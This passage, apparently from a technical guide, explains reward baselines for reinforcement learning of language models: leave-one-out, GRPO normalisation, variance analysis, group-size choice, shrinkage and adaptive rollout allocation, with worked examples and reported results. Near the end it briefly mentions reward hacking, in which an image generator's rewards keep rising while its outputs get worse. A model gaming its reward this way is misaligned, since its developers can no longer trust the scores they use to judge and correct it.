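The third candidate beats two of the other three and still gets an advantage of zero, because its one large loss cancels its two small wins. The advantages always sum to zero, since each lead counts as a positive for one candidate and an equal negative for the other.

This identity connects the baseline to preferences, since the Bradley–Terry model also uses only reward differences. Solving its formula for the difference gives

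r_i − r_j = log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)],

so if the reward model is right, A_i is the average log-odds that response i beats another member of its group. The best candidate's lead of 3 over the second best, for instance, means odds of about 20 to 1.

The whole gradient estimate can also be written in pairs:

ĝ = (1 / [K(K − 1)]) Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j)(d_i − d_j).

Each pair makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable, in proportion to the difference in their rewards. With K = 2, this update is ½(r_1 − r_2)(d_1 − d_2), a form that also appears within the two-sample estimator of Titsias and Shi. A group of four therefore trains the policy on six comparisons, using only four scores from the reward model. We can sum the rewards once and get each response's baseline by subtracting its own reward from the total and dividing by K − 1, without computing the six differences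 separately.

### Including a response in its own baseline

It is simpler still to subtract the same number from every reward, the mean r̄ of the whole group. This looks like a mistake, because r̄ contains r_i and so changes with the response, and subtracting a response's own reward was what left the two-response policy with nothing to learn. The damage turns out to be small. The other rewards add up to K r̄ − r_i, so

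A_i = r_i − (K r̄ − r_i) / (K − 1) = (K / (K − 1)) (r_i − r̄).

For the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, the group mean is 3 and the deviations from it are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Multiplying these deviations by 4/3 gives the leave-one-out advantages.

Using the group mean therefore multiplies every advantage, and with it the expected gradient, by (K − 1)/K. The gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to half its size with two candidates, three quarters with four, and 94% with sixteen. A developer can undo this by raising the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. (Statisticians divide by K − 1 instead of K when they estimate a variance from a sample, for the same reason. Titsias and Shi write the leave-one-out estimator as a sample covariance between rewards and direction terms, with that same K − 1.)

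*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares using the group mean to being graded on a curve that includes your own score, and describes leave-one-out as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". If the two methods differ only in which mean they subtract, they are even closer than that description suggests, because their gradients for a given batch point in exactly the same direction.

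The factor can matter when the loss contains a separate penalty for moving away from the initial model, because smaller advantages give that penalty more relative weight. It can also matter when group sizes differ between prompts, because the factor then differs too, and prompts with small groups count for less than they should.

### GRPO and the standard deviation

Most developers now meet the group mean as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024. Its advantage is

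A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the square root of their average squared distance from r̄. For 1, 2, 3 and 6, s is 1.87 and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Starting from leave-one-out advantages would make no difference. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardising them gives exactly the GRPO advantage, because the factor K/(K − 1) appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels.

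GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which stops an update once a token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. As Lambert describes it, GRPO usually adds the penalty for moving away from the initial model to the loss as a separate term, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages. Neither choice depends on the baseline, and Lambert notes that developers could combine the leave-one-out advantage with PPO's clipping.

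Dividing by s removes the effect of reward scale, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. This is useful with reward models, whose scale can depend on incidental details such as how many candidates were in each training comparison. But s differs from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it also changes how much each prompt counts.

If a mathematics problem has eight candidate answers, each earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the effect of the division depends on how many are correct. With four correct, the standard deviation s is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. With one or seven correct, s is about 0.33, so the division triples them. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness, and reports that in 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes the division. He also sees a drawback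 to removing it, since the model may learn most from a problem that only one candidate in eight solves.

We can work out what the policy is then maximising. Let p be the probability that it solves a given problem. In a large group s is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the expected gradient for that problem is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Leaving clipping and penalties aside, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the problems instead of the average of p. On that scale, going from 1% to 6% correct is worth about three times as much as going from 50% to 55%, and so is going from 94% to 99%. A developer who cares about the total number of problems solved would value all three equally. (If s is close to zero, the division can also magnify meaningless differences between rewards.)

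Dividing every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the advantages on a steady scale without reweighting the prompts against each other, because every prompt gets the same divisor. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tests this in a method called RLOO++, on models that call external tools while solving mathematics problems. RLOO++ starts from leave-one-out advantages, divides them by the batch standard deviation, and then rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.3. It also subtracts the batch mean, but this should change nothing, since the advantages in each group already sum to zero.

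Without the division, the two families are nearly the same. Han and Hu call Dr. GRPO "practically equivalent" to RLOO because their advantages differ only by the constant factor.

### Stored responses as a baseline

The other responses can be sampled before training begins. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew up to five responses to each prompt from the initial model, scored them with the reward model and stored the mean score. During PPO training, they subtracted this mean from the reward for the policy's new response to the same prompt. They called the result a *contrastive reward*.

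The extra responses are sampled only once. Storing five for each of 10,000 prompts takes 50,000 responses and 50,000 runs of the reward model. After that, applying the baseline takes one subtraction each time a prompt comes up. Leave-one-out needs at least two new responses each time, but it also uses them to train the policy, whereas the stored responses serve only as a baseline.

Shen and colleagues used contrastive rewards to train models based on Llama 7B, an open model from 2023, and compared them with models trained by plain PPO. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses, and human annotators settled the cases where it called a tie or its choice changed with the order of the responses. On 100 prompts testing harmlessness, the contrastive version won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%. The margins were smaller with a separate reward model, UltraRM, which scored the contrastive version higher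 in 54.4% of cases on a general dialogue dataset and 51.8% on a safety dataset. With a single stored response, the figure for general dialogue was 49.2%, so one sample seems to have been too noisy to help there. In further experiments with Mistral-7B, contrastive rewards cut the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous answers from 11.6% to 4.3%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, hardly changed (6.90 against 6.88).

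The summarisation results are harder to use. Shen and colleagues report gains over PPO of 3 points with one stored response and 15 points with three, but these gains don't follow from the win and loss rates printed beside them.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the baseline. Shen and colleagues multiplied the contrastive rewards by a factor that made their running mean match that of the original rewards. At the start of training the policy is the initial model, so contrastive rewards average about zero and this factor can be very large. It magnifies the differences between responses but not the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and this alone could change the results. The stored mean is one number per prompt, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. Any benefit must therefore come from steadier updates or from the rescaling, although Shen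 and colleagues argue that contrastive rewards make training more robust to the reward model's mistakes.

Stored responses become outdated as the policy improves. Suppose the initial model averages 3 on a prompt, and after some training the policy's responses earn 7, 8, 9 and 12. Subtracting 3 gives 4, 5, 6 and 9, so even the worst response gets a positive score. Leave-one-out still gives −8/3, −4/3, 0 and 4, the same as before the improvement. The outdated baseline still causes no bias, but it removes less of the variance as training continues. Shen and colleagues use PPO, whose second network can learn the remaining offset, so an outdated baseline probably does less harm there than it would in plain REINFORCE. They suggest sampling new references from the trained policy and starting a second round, but leave this to future work and don't measure how quickly the old references become less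 useful.

### The comparison with PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO solves a problem that mostly doesn't arise with language models. PPO accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, which makes sense for a policy that starts from random parameters and can receive destructively large updates. But a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments, PPO earned higher rewards when it accepted less bias to reduce variance, and removing its clipping did no harm.

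They then compared complete methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with reference responses from the datasets.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, K = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Leave-one-out, K = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
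| Training on the best of 4 only | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| Training on the best of 2 only | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The lead over PPO is large everywhere, but part of it may reflect a PPO run that went wrong. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for leave-one-out with four candidates, and responses that short will lose many comparisons. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

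The moving-average row is a better test of the baseline. That method subtracts the average reward over all of training so far, which is the same number for easy and hard prompts. Replacing it with the rewards of three other candidates raised the win rate by 5.8 to 8.8 points. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the larger group also gives each update more responses to learn from.

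RAFT uses the same samples but trains on only the best one. It scored between 0.8 and 9.9 points below leave-one-out in all six comparisons with equal K. Its performance also fell more when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, as expected of a method that depends entirely on picking the right sample. They didn't check GPT-4's judgments against people's or study what happens when a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

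Hugging Face repeated the summarisation experiment with its own code and reached 78.7% with K = 2. Without PPO's second network, training needed three models in memory instead of four. Hugging Face reports that training used roughly 50 to 70% less memory and ran two to three times as fast.

### Group baselines in 2025 and 2026

GRPO has since become the usual starting point. *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, advises developers to begin with plain GRPO and change it only to fix a particular failure. For example, it recommends the changes from Dr. GRPO if responses keep getting longer or easy prompts dominate. The 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes two newer algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, that keep GRPO's group-relative advantage but handle responses from an older copy of the policy differently. GSPO computes one probability ratio for a whole response, and CISPO caps the ratio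 without cutting off any token's gradient.

Leave-one-out (RLOO) is still regularly used alongside GRPO. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trains with both and describes them as the two common methods that don't use a second network. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) studies models that learn where to click on a screen, and reports more stable training and better results with RLOO than with GRPO.

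The two baselines differ only by a constant, so such results need another explanation. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) looked for one while training agents that search the web and read pages to answer questions, where RLOO again did much better than GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and averages each response's loss over its length, but removing both steps brought no clear improvement. The researchers concluded that RLOO did better mainly because their RLOO runs sampled from the current policy for every update, while their GRPO runs learned from responses that an outdated copy had written.

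*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects to group baselines because they require generating several responses to a prompt for each update, and because the mean of so few rewards is a noisy estimate of how well the policy does on that prompt.

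## How much variance does the baseline remove, and how many candidates are worth sampling?

Subtracting the leave-one-out baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so its usefulness depends on how much variance it removes. We can calculate that reduction exactly for the earlier policy that writes A or B with equal probability, where the direction term is +½ for A and −½ for B. If A earns 11 and B earns 10, the true gradient is ½ × 11 × ½ − ½ × 10 × ½ = 0.25.

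Suppose each update uses two samples.

| Samples | Probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | ¼ | (5.5 + 5.5)/2 = 5.5 | 0 |
| One of each | ½ | (5.5 − 5)/2 = 0.25 | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 |
| B and B | ¼ | (−5 − 5)/2 = −5 | 0 |

Both estimates average 0.25, the true gradient. Without a baseline, the estimate is off by 5.25 in half of all groups and exact in the rest, so its variance is ½ × 5.25², or about 13.8. With leave-one-out, the estimate is off by 0.25 in every group, so its variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, about 220 times smaller.

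That factor is so large because both rewards are close to 10. If A earned 1 and B earned 0, the true gradient and every leave-one-out estimate would be the same, but the estimate without a baseline would have far lower variance.

| Candidates | No baseline, rewards 11 and 10 | No baseline, rewards 1 and 0 | Leave-one-out, either rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
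| 8 | 3.4 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

When rewards are 1 and 0, as is usual for marking mathematics answers, using no baseline gives lower variance than leave-one-out with two candidates and the same variance with three. A baseline of exactly 10.5 (or 0.5 for rewards of 1 and 0) would leave no variance in this example, so all the leave-one-out variance comes from estimating the average reward from the other candidates.

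### The variance of one advantage

If the K rewards are independent and each has variance σ², a candidate's reward and its leave-one-out baseline are also independent, so their variances add:

Var(A_i) = σ² + σ²/(K − 1) = σ²(1 + 1/(K − 1)).

The variance is 2σ² with two candidates, 1.33σ² with four, 1.14σ² with eight and 1.07σ² with sixteen. If the developer instead compares every candidate with one reference response, the variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ² however many candidates there are, because the baseline is always a single reward.

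Subtracting a baseline helps because it removes the average reward, which would otherwise multiply every direction term. It also makes the advantage more variable than the reward, whose variance is only σ². In the example, the average squared reward is 110.5, and the average squared advantage in a group of two is 0.5.

These formulas give the variance of one advantage, but the gradient averages many advantages, each multiplied by its direction term. An unusually good reference response lowers every advantage in the group at once, and this shared error averages out slowly. With eight candidates in the two-response example, the gradient has a variance of 0.0022 with leave-one-out and 0.0089 when one candidate is the reference for the other seven. The second variance is four times the first, although the variances of the individual advantages differ by a factor of only 1.75.

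### What happens when pairs overlap

The leave-one-out gradient is an average over pairs of candidates, and each candidate belongs to several pairs. Statisticians have a theory for such averages, which they call *U-statistics*. A U-statistic of order two averages a symmetric function of two observations, one that doesn't depend on their order, over every pair in the sample. The ordinary sample variance is an example, where the function is half the squared difference. For the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, the six pairs give 0.5, 2, 12.5, 0.5, 8 and 4.5. Their average is 4.67, the same as the sum of squared deviations from the mean, 14, divided by K − 1 = 3.

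Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the GRPO gradient, without its division by the standard deviation, is also a U-statistic of order two. It averages ½(r_i − r_j)(d_i − d_j) over pairs of responses, as in the pairwise form of the leave-one-out gradient.

Wassily Hoeffding, who introduced U-statistics in 1948, also showed how to calculate their variance. His decomposition splits each pair's value into the overall average, a separate contribution from each member, and a remainder that depends on the combination. A member's contribution is the amount it adds on average across all possible partners. These pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging the contributions of a group's K members gives a variance proportional to 1/K. The group has K(K − 1)/2 remainders, so the variance of their average falls much faster, in proportion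 to 1/[K(K − 1)].

μ is the policy's true average reward on the prompt, and g is the prompt's true gradient. Over all its pairs, candidate i's own contribution to the error is (r_i − μ)d_i − g, the error it would have if the developer used μ as the baseline. The remainder for a pair is −½[(r_j − μ)d_i + (r_i − μ)d_j], which comes from using each candidate's reward in place of μ in the other's baseline.

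A training step also samples prompts. With B prompts and K candidates for each, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true gradient) is

MSE = c₁/B + c₂/(BK) + c₃/[BK(K − 1)].

The first term exists because the true gradient differs between prompts, and c₁ measures how far these gradients lie from their average. Sampling more candidates per prompt does not reduce this term. The second term is the error that remains with a perfect baseline, and the third is the error added by estimating that baseline from the group. The constant c₃ is the average over prompts of E‖d‖² Var(r) + ‖g‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of the direction term. Zhou and colleagues gave only the order of magnitude of the third term, 1/(BK²). *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from November, gives the exact version.

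The two-response example has one prompt, so there is no variation between prompts, and a perfect baseline leaves no error. So c₁ and c₂ are zero, and c₃ = ¼ × ¼ + 0.25² = 1/8. With K = 2, the formula gives 1/16, which matches the 0.0625 found above.

### How close is this to a perfect baseline?

Zhou and colleagues compare leave-one-out with an *oracle*, an imaginary algorithm that knows μ for every prompt. The oracle's error lacks the third term, so the gap between the two closes as K grows. How fast it closes depends on the ratio c₃/c₂, which Gong and colleagues found to be between 0.91 and 1.01 on five training datasets. If the two constants are equal, the second and third terms add up to c₂/[B(K − 1)]. Leave-one-out with K candidates then has the same within-prompt error as the oracle with K − 1, so not knowing the average reward is about equivalent to having one fewer candidate per prompt.

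Zhou and colleagues tested the comparison on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, such as three-step additions and integer divisions. They used three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in order of increasing ability: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version with worked examples in its prompt. For group sizes from 4 to 64, they estimated each gradient many times and measured the error. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every case. Leave-one-out was close to the oracle with eight candidates and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64.

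The formula for the error needs little more than bounded rewards and independently sampled prompts and responses. Zhou and colleagues also claim that for large groups no baseline depending only on the prompt can do better, but this requires the squared length of the direction term to be uncorrelated with the reward. That assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the policy writes A 90% of the time, again for rewards of 11 and 10. The direction terms are now 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so the worse response has a much longer one. The oracle baseline, which is the average reward of 10.9, is a natural benchmark, but it leaves a variance of 0.058 per sample here, while a baseline of 10.1 leaves none because both responses then give an update of exactly 0.09.

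To extend the result from one gradient to the trained policy, Zhou and colleagues also assume that average reward changes smoothly with the parameters and that the gradient can be zero only where the policy is optimal. The second assumption rules out training runs that stall at a mediocre policy, which is a lot to assume about a language model. Their main analysis also leaves out reward standardisation, the reuse of old samples and the penalty for moving away from the initial model, though a supplement extends parts of the analysis to cover them.

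### Splitting a budget between prompts and candidates

Generating responses takes up much of the training time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, timed the main operations in a training step on a single GPU, and generation took about 76% of the total for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 60% for a 7-billion one. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also identifies it as a major cost at every scale it examined. So suppose a developer can afford N responses per step, and has to choose between more prompts and more candidates for each one. (If a judge compares candidates in pairs, large groups have an extra cost that this calculation ignores.)

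With N = BK fixed, multiplying the error by N gives

N × MSE = c₁K + c₂ + c₃/(K − 1).

Larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so the first term rises. The last one falls because the baseline improves. The middle one stays the same however the developer divides the budget. Setting the derivative to zero gives c₁ = c₃/(K − 1)², and therefore

K* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

Gong and colleagues call this the GRPO scaling law. Zhou and colleagues derived K* = √(c₃/c₁), without the added 1, because they used K² in place of K(K − 1). Neither formula contains N, so a developer who doubles the budget should double the number of prompts and keep the group size the same.

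Gong and colleagues estimated the constants after 150 training steps, using very large samples (3,200 prompts with 3,200 responses each for most tasks). Three of the five tasks were synthetic puzzles, such as converting numbers between bases. The other two were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and DAPO-Math-17k, a set of harder competition-style problems. For four of the five tasks, the table gives the measured ratio, the best group size it implies, and how much the error grows at other group sizes with N fixed.

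| Task | c₃/c₁ | K* | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | +19% | 0% | +19% | +73% | +187% | +418% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | +49% | +6% | 0% | +8% | +33% | +87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18.1 | +73% | +19% | +4% | 0% | +2% | +10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 23.5 | +78% | +21% | +6% | +1% | 0% | +4% |

For the two mathematics datasets, anything from 8 to 64 is within about 10% of the best. This is because the middle term, which no choice of K can change, makes up about 90% of the error. Groups of two are expensive on every task. Large groups do real harm only on the narrow puzzles, where c₁ is relatively large and sampling more prompts would have reduced the error more. (The constants come from the gradients of only the last four of the model's 28 layers, so they may differ for the whole model.)

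When the curve is this flat, the effect of group size is hard to detect in finished models. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step and groups of 4 to 128, running each setting five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at four of the five checkpoints, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. For the same model and dataset, the constants that Gong and colleagues measured give an optimal group size of 18. The error is only 2% higher at 32, so the two results are compatible.

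Zhou and colleagues then varied the budget, training a 7-billion-parameter model once for each setting on MATH, a dataset of harder problems. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per step and 128 with 4,096. They suspect the best size increased because the number of prompts was limited, which the theory ignores. Chance is at least as good an explanation. With the smallest budget, accuracy was 76.8% for groups of 4, 74.9% for groups of 8 and 77.5% for groups of 16, but a curve with a single peak can't dip between 4 and 16. With the largest budget, all six group sizes were within one percentage point of each other.

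### Choosing the group size during training

Zhou and colleagues call the best group size universal, meaning that it depends on the task and model but not on the budget or the length of training. They get a single size for the whole run by setting the constants to their largest values over all possible parameters. Gong and colleagues let the constants change as the policy learns, and found that the best size changes too. The size that suited the first step tended to be too large soon afterwards.

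Their method therefore measures the constants at the start, at step 25, and every 50 steps from step 50. Each time, it samples a pilot batch of prompts and responses, estimates c₁ and c₃, and sets K until the next measurement. c₁ is hard to estimate because it is tiny compared with the noise in a prompt's estimated gradient. Without a correction, that noise makes prompts look more different than they are, so the method picks groups that are too small. Subtracting the expected noise fixes this on average, but in a small pilot the corrected estimate of c₁ can be zero or negative, and the formula then gives the largest group allowed.

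Gong and colleagues choose K pessimistically, by adding a multiple of the standard error to the estimated error for each K and taking the K with the lowest total. Uncertainty in c₁ matters most when K is large, so this discourages very large groups unless the evidence for them is good. Some overshooting is acceptable, because using a group size of K instead of the best size, K*, adds c₁(K − K*)²/(K − 1) to N × MSE. If K* is 18, using 8 adds about four times as much error as using 28.

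Averaged over several tasks and stages of training, the pessimistic rule gave a lower gradient error than both simpler rules in 27 of the 30 combinations of pilot batch and group size tested. Compared with fixed groups of 2 to 64 in training, this adaptive rule generally gave the highest test accuracy on the synthetic tasks and GSM8K, with five runs per setting. It also gave the highest average pass rate on three programming benchmarks. The pilots added 7 to 10% to training time.

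The result for the largest model, Qwen3-8B trained on the DAPO problems, is less certain. Averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 45.1% with adaptive groups, 44.5% with groups of 64, 44.2% with 16 and 43.7% with 8. But groups of 32 scored only 41.4%, which does not fit the idea that accuracy follows the smooth error curve. Variation between runs of this size could easily account for the adaptive method's lead of 0.7 points.

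The theory covers a single update by plain gradient ascent. Gong and colleagues note that it leaves out Adam, the more widely used optimiser, and PPO-style repeated updates. It also does not show whether a developer with a fixed total budget should take a few accurate steps or many noisy ones.

### Borrowing from other prompts

With few candidates a prompt's own mean is noisy, but the batch also contains the rewards for every other prompt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine the two sources:

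b_i = (1 − λ) × (mean of the other candidates) + λ × (mean reward on the other prompts).

The idea goes back to the statistician Charles Stein, who showed in 1956 that the obvious way of estimating three or more averages from normally distributed data, each from its own observations, is not the best. Pulling the estimates towards a common value reduces their total error, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. Zeng and colleagues derive the best amount of pull for this setting without assuming normal data:

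λ* = [(B − 1)/B] × v/(s + v).

Here v is the average variance of the leave-one-out mean, and s is the variance of the true average rewards across prompts. If the prompts are about equally hard, s is small and the baseline moves towards the batch average. If the prompts differ a lot in difficulty, or each has many candidates, the baseline stays close to the leave-one-out mean. The gradient remains unbiased because neither mean includes the candidate's own reward and the method estimates λ from the other prompts.

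Suppose a policy's success rates on a large set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average variance of a right-or-wrong reward is then 1/6, and the variance of the success rates is 1/12. With four candidates, the baseline's sampling variance v is 1/18, so the best shrinkage weight λ* is 0.4, and shrinkage cuts the baseline's mean squared error by 40%. The average squared advantage falls by only 10%, from 0.222 to 0.200, because most of it comes from the candidate's own reward. With 16 candidates, shrinkage reduces the average squared advantage by less than 1%.

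Zeng and colleagues report that shrinkage lowered gradient variance by 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% relative to leave-one-out in four training runs. The 67% reduction is more than the baseline alone should achieve. If c₂ and c₃ are about equal, as Gong and colleagues measured, even the oracle would cut the variance by at most a quarter with four candidates and a half with two. The two policies in each comparison were trained separately, so they probably differed in other ways that affect the variance when it was measured. Zeng and colleagues also compared the baselines on saved checkpoints, which avoids this problem, and shrinkage still gave gradients closer to the true one.

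The paper's most direct comparison used a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, with five random seeds per setting. Shrinkage reached 55.2% accuracy with two candidates, 57.3% with four and 58.9% with eight, compared with 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% for the best of five other baselines in each case. Among those alternatives, averaging over the whole batch did relatively well with two candidates and per-prompt means did best with eight, which fits the theory.

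Reward model scores include an arbitrary constant c(x) for each prompt, which right-or-wrong marks don't have. Leave-one-out cancels this constant, but a baseline that borrows from other prompts brings part of it back. This adds variance but not bias, and the formula limits the added variance because constants that vary widely across prompts increase s, which reduces λ.

Zeng and colleagues tested this case too, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. Replacing leave-one-out with shrinkage raised the win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on Arena-Hard, from 5.6% to 7.4% on its second version, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. The first gain is smaller than the standard error of an Arena-Hard win rate, which is roughly two points, but shrinkage did better in all three comparisons.

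### Giving some prompts more candidates

All the methods so far give every prompt the same K. But if the policy almost always solves a problem, its rewards hardly vary, and the samples might do more good elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues work out how to share them for right-or-wrong rewards. Under their assumptions, a prompt that the policy solves with probability p and that receives K_q candidates has a leave-one-out gradient variance proportional to p(1 − p)/(K_q − 1). Minimising the sum for a fixed total gives

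K_q − 1 ∝ √(p(1 − p)),

within limits the developer sets on the smallest and largest group. With 16 candidates for two prompts, one solved half the time and one solved 10% of the time, the best split is 10 and 6. It lowers the total variance by about 6% compared with 8 each. If the harder prompt's success rate is only 1%, the best split is 13 and 3, and the saving is 31%. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives a general version, in which the best variance is proportional to (Σσ_i)² and the variance with equal groups to the number of prompts times Σσ_i², where σ_i² measures the noise from prompt i. The two are equal if all prompts are equally noisy, so the method pays off only when they differ.

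Nguyen and colleagues derive their formula by replacing each direction term with its length and assuming that this length is unrelated to the reward and equally variable for every prompt. They also have to predict p before sampling, which their method, VIP, does with a Gaussian process. This statistical model here assumes that similar prompts have similar success rates, and VIP updates it after every step. Prediction and allocation add about 1% to training time.

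They trained three models with an average of eight candidates per prompt and tested them on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The table shows mean accuracy over 32 attempts.

| Model | Leave-one-out | With VIP | Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | With VIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3.4% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 23.7% |

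VIP helped in all six comparisons, but most of its largest gain, 6.3 points in the first row, could come from an unlucky leave-one-out run. With equal groups of eight, the leave-one-out and group-mean advantages differ only by a factor of 8/7, yet the leave-one-out run scored 3.4% and the group-mean run scored 7.9%. Results on the 2025 competition were more mixed, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model VIP lowered the group-mean score from 7.6% to 6.1%.

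Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, recommend nearly the opposite. They point out that if every candidate for a prompt gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Their method, AdaRoll, samples candidates one at a time. Once a prompt has both right and wrong answers, it tends to spend the remaining budget on prompts that don't yet have both. In their illustration, two prompts of medium difficulty get two candidates each, an easy prompt gets five and a hard one gets seven, whereas VIP would favour the medium prompts.

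The disagreement arises because VIP minimises noise, while AdaRoll is designed to get a usable update from every prompt. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time produces little noise because it usually produces no update at all. GRPO with AdaRoll beat ordinary GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 11.2 percentage points, with the same total number of responses. The gains were larger on datasets with a wider spread of difficulty. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

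AdaRoll's rule makes the group size depend on the rewards, which can bias the gradient estimate. Take the two-response policy with rewards of 1 and 0, and suppose the developer stops after two candidates if they differ and otherwise samples two more. The leave-one-out estimate then averages 0.354, while the true gradient is 0.25. With right-or-wrong rewards, this early stopping changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its average gradient, much like GRPO's division by the standard deviation. VIP avoids the problem by fixing the group sizes before collecting any new rewards, and Gong and colleagues avoid it by discarding their pilot samples.

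Pilot-Commit, a method from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), samples a few pilot responses to each prompt and uses the rest of the budget only on prompts whose success rate falls within a chosen range. The range extends further towards 0 than towards 1, because a prompt the policy rarely solves may soon become informative, while the policy has little left to learn from one it nearly always solves. Pilot-Commit also trains on the pilot responses, so here too the rewards affect which samples are used in training.

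*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) measures the saving in responses instead of accuracy. It uses dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing new prompts until enough groups contain both right and wrong answers, as the point of comparison. The paper's sequential method, SARA, matched a competing method on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while using 22% fewer responses than dynamic sampling. SARA and the competing method combined did slightly better than dynamic sampling while using 67% fewer responses.

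## How do pairwise verdicts become a reward for each response?

All the baselines so far start from a reward for each candidate. To get these rewards from a pairwise judge's verdicts, developers either compare every pair and count each candidate's wins, or pick one candidate from the group and compare each of the others with it.

### Counting wins

Suppose a judge compares the four answers about the sky in all six pairs, and its verdicts match the order A, B, C, D. Each answer's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

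w_i = (number of other candidates that i beats) / (K − 1).

A's win rate is 1, B's is 2/3, C's is 1/3 and D's is 0. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates as the rewards in GRPO, so s in the advantage formula is the standard deviation of the group's win rates.

Win rates preserve the order of the responses but not how far apart their rewards are. The table uses the same four candidates as before, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, assuming that the response with the higher reward wins every comparison.

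| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage from rewards | Win rate | GRPO advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.34 |

If we replace every positive lead in the leave-one-out advantage with +1 and every negative one with −1, the average lead becomes 2w_i − 1, where w_i is the response's win rate. The candidate with a reward of 3 has an advantage of zero under the scores but a positive one under the win rates, because win rates ignore the size of its one loss.

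Wang and colleagues train image generators and wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy's rewards keep rising while its images get worse. They attribute it to what they call an *illusory advantage*. Reward models often give similar images almost the same score, and GRPO then divides the tiny differences by a tiny standard deviation. Win rates range from 0 to 1 however close the scores are, so their standard deviation is not tiny.

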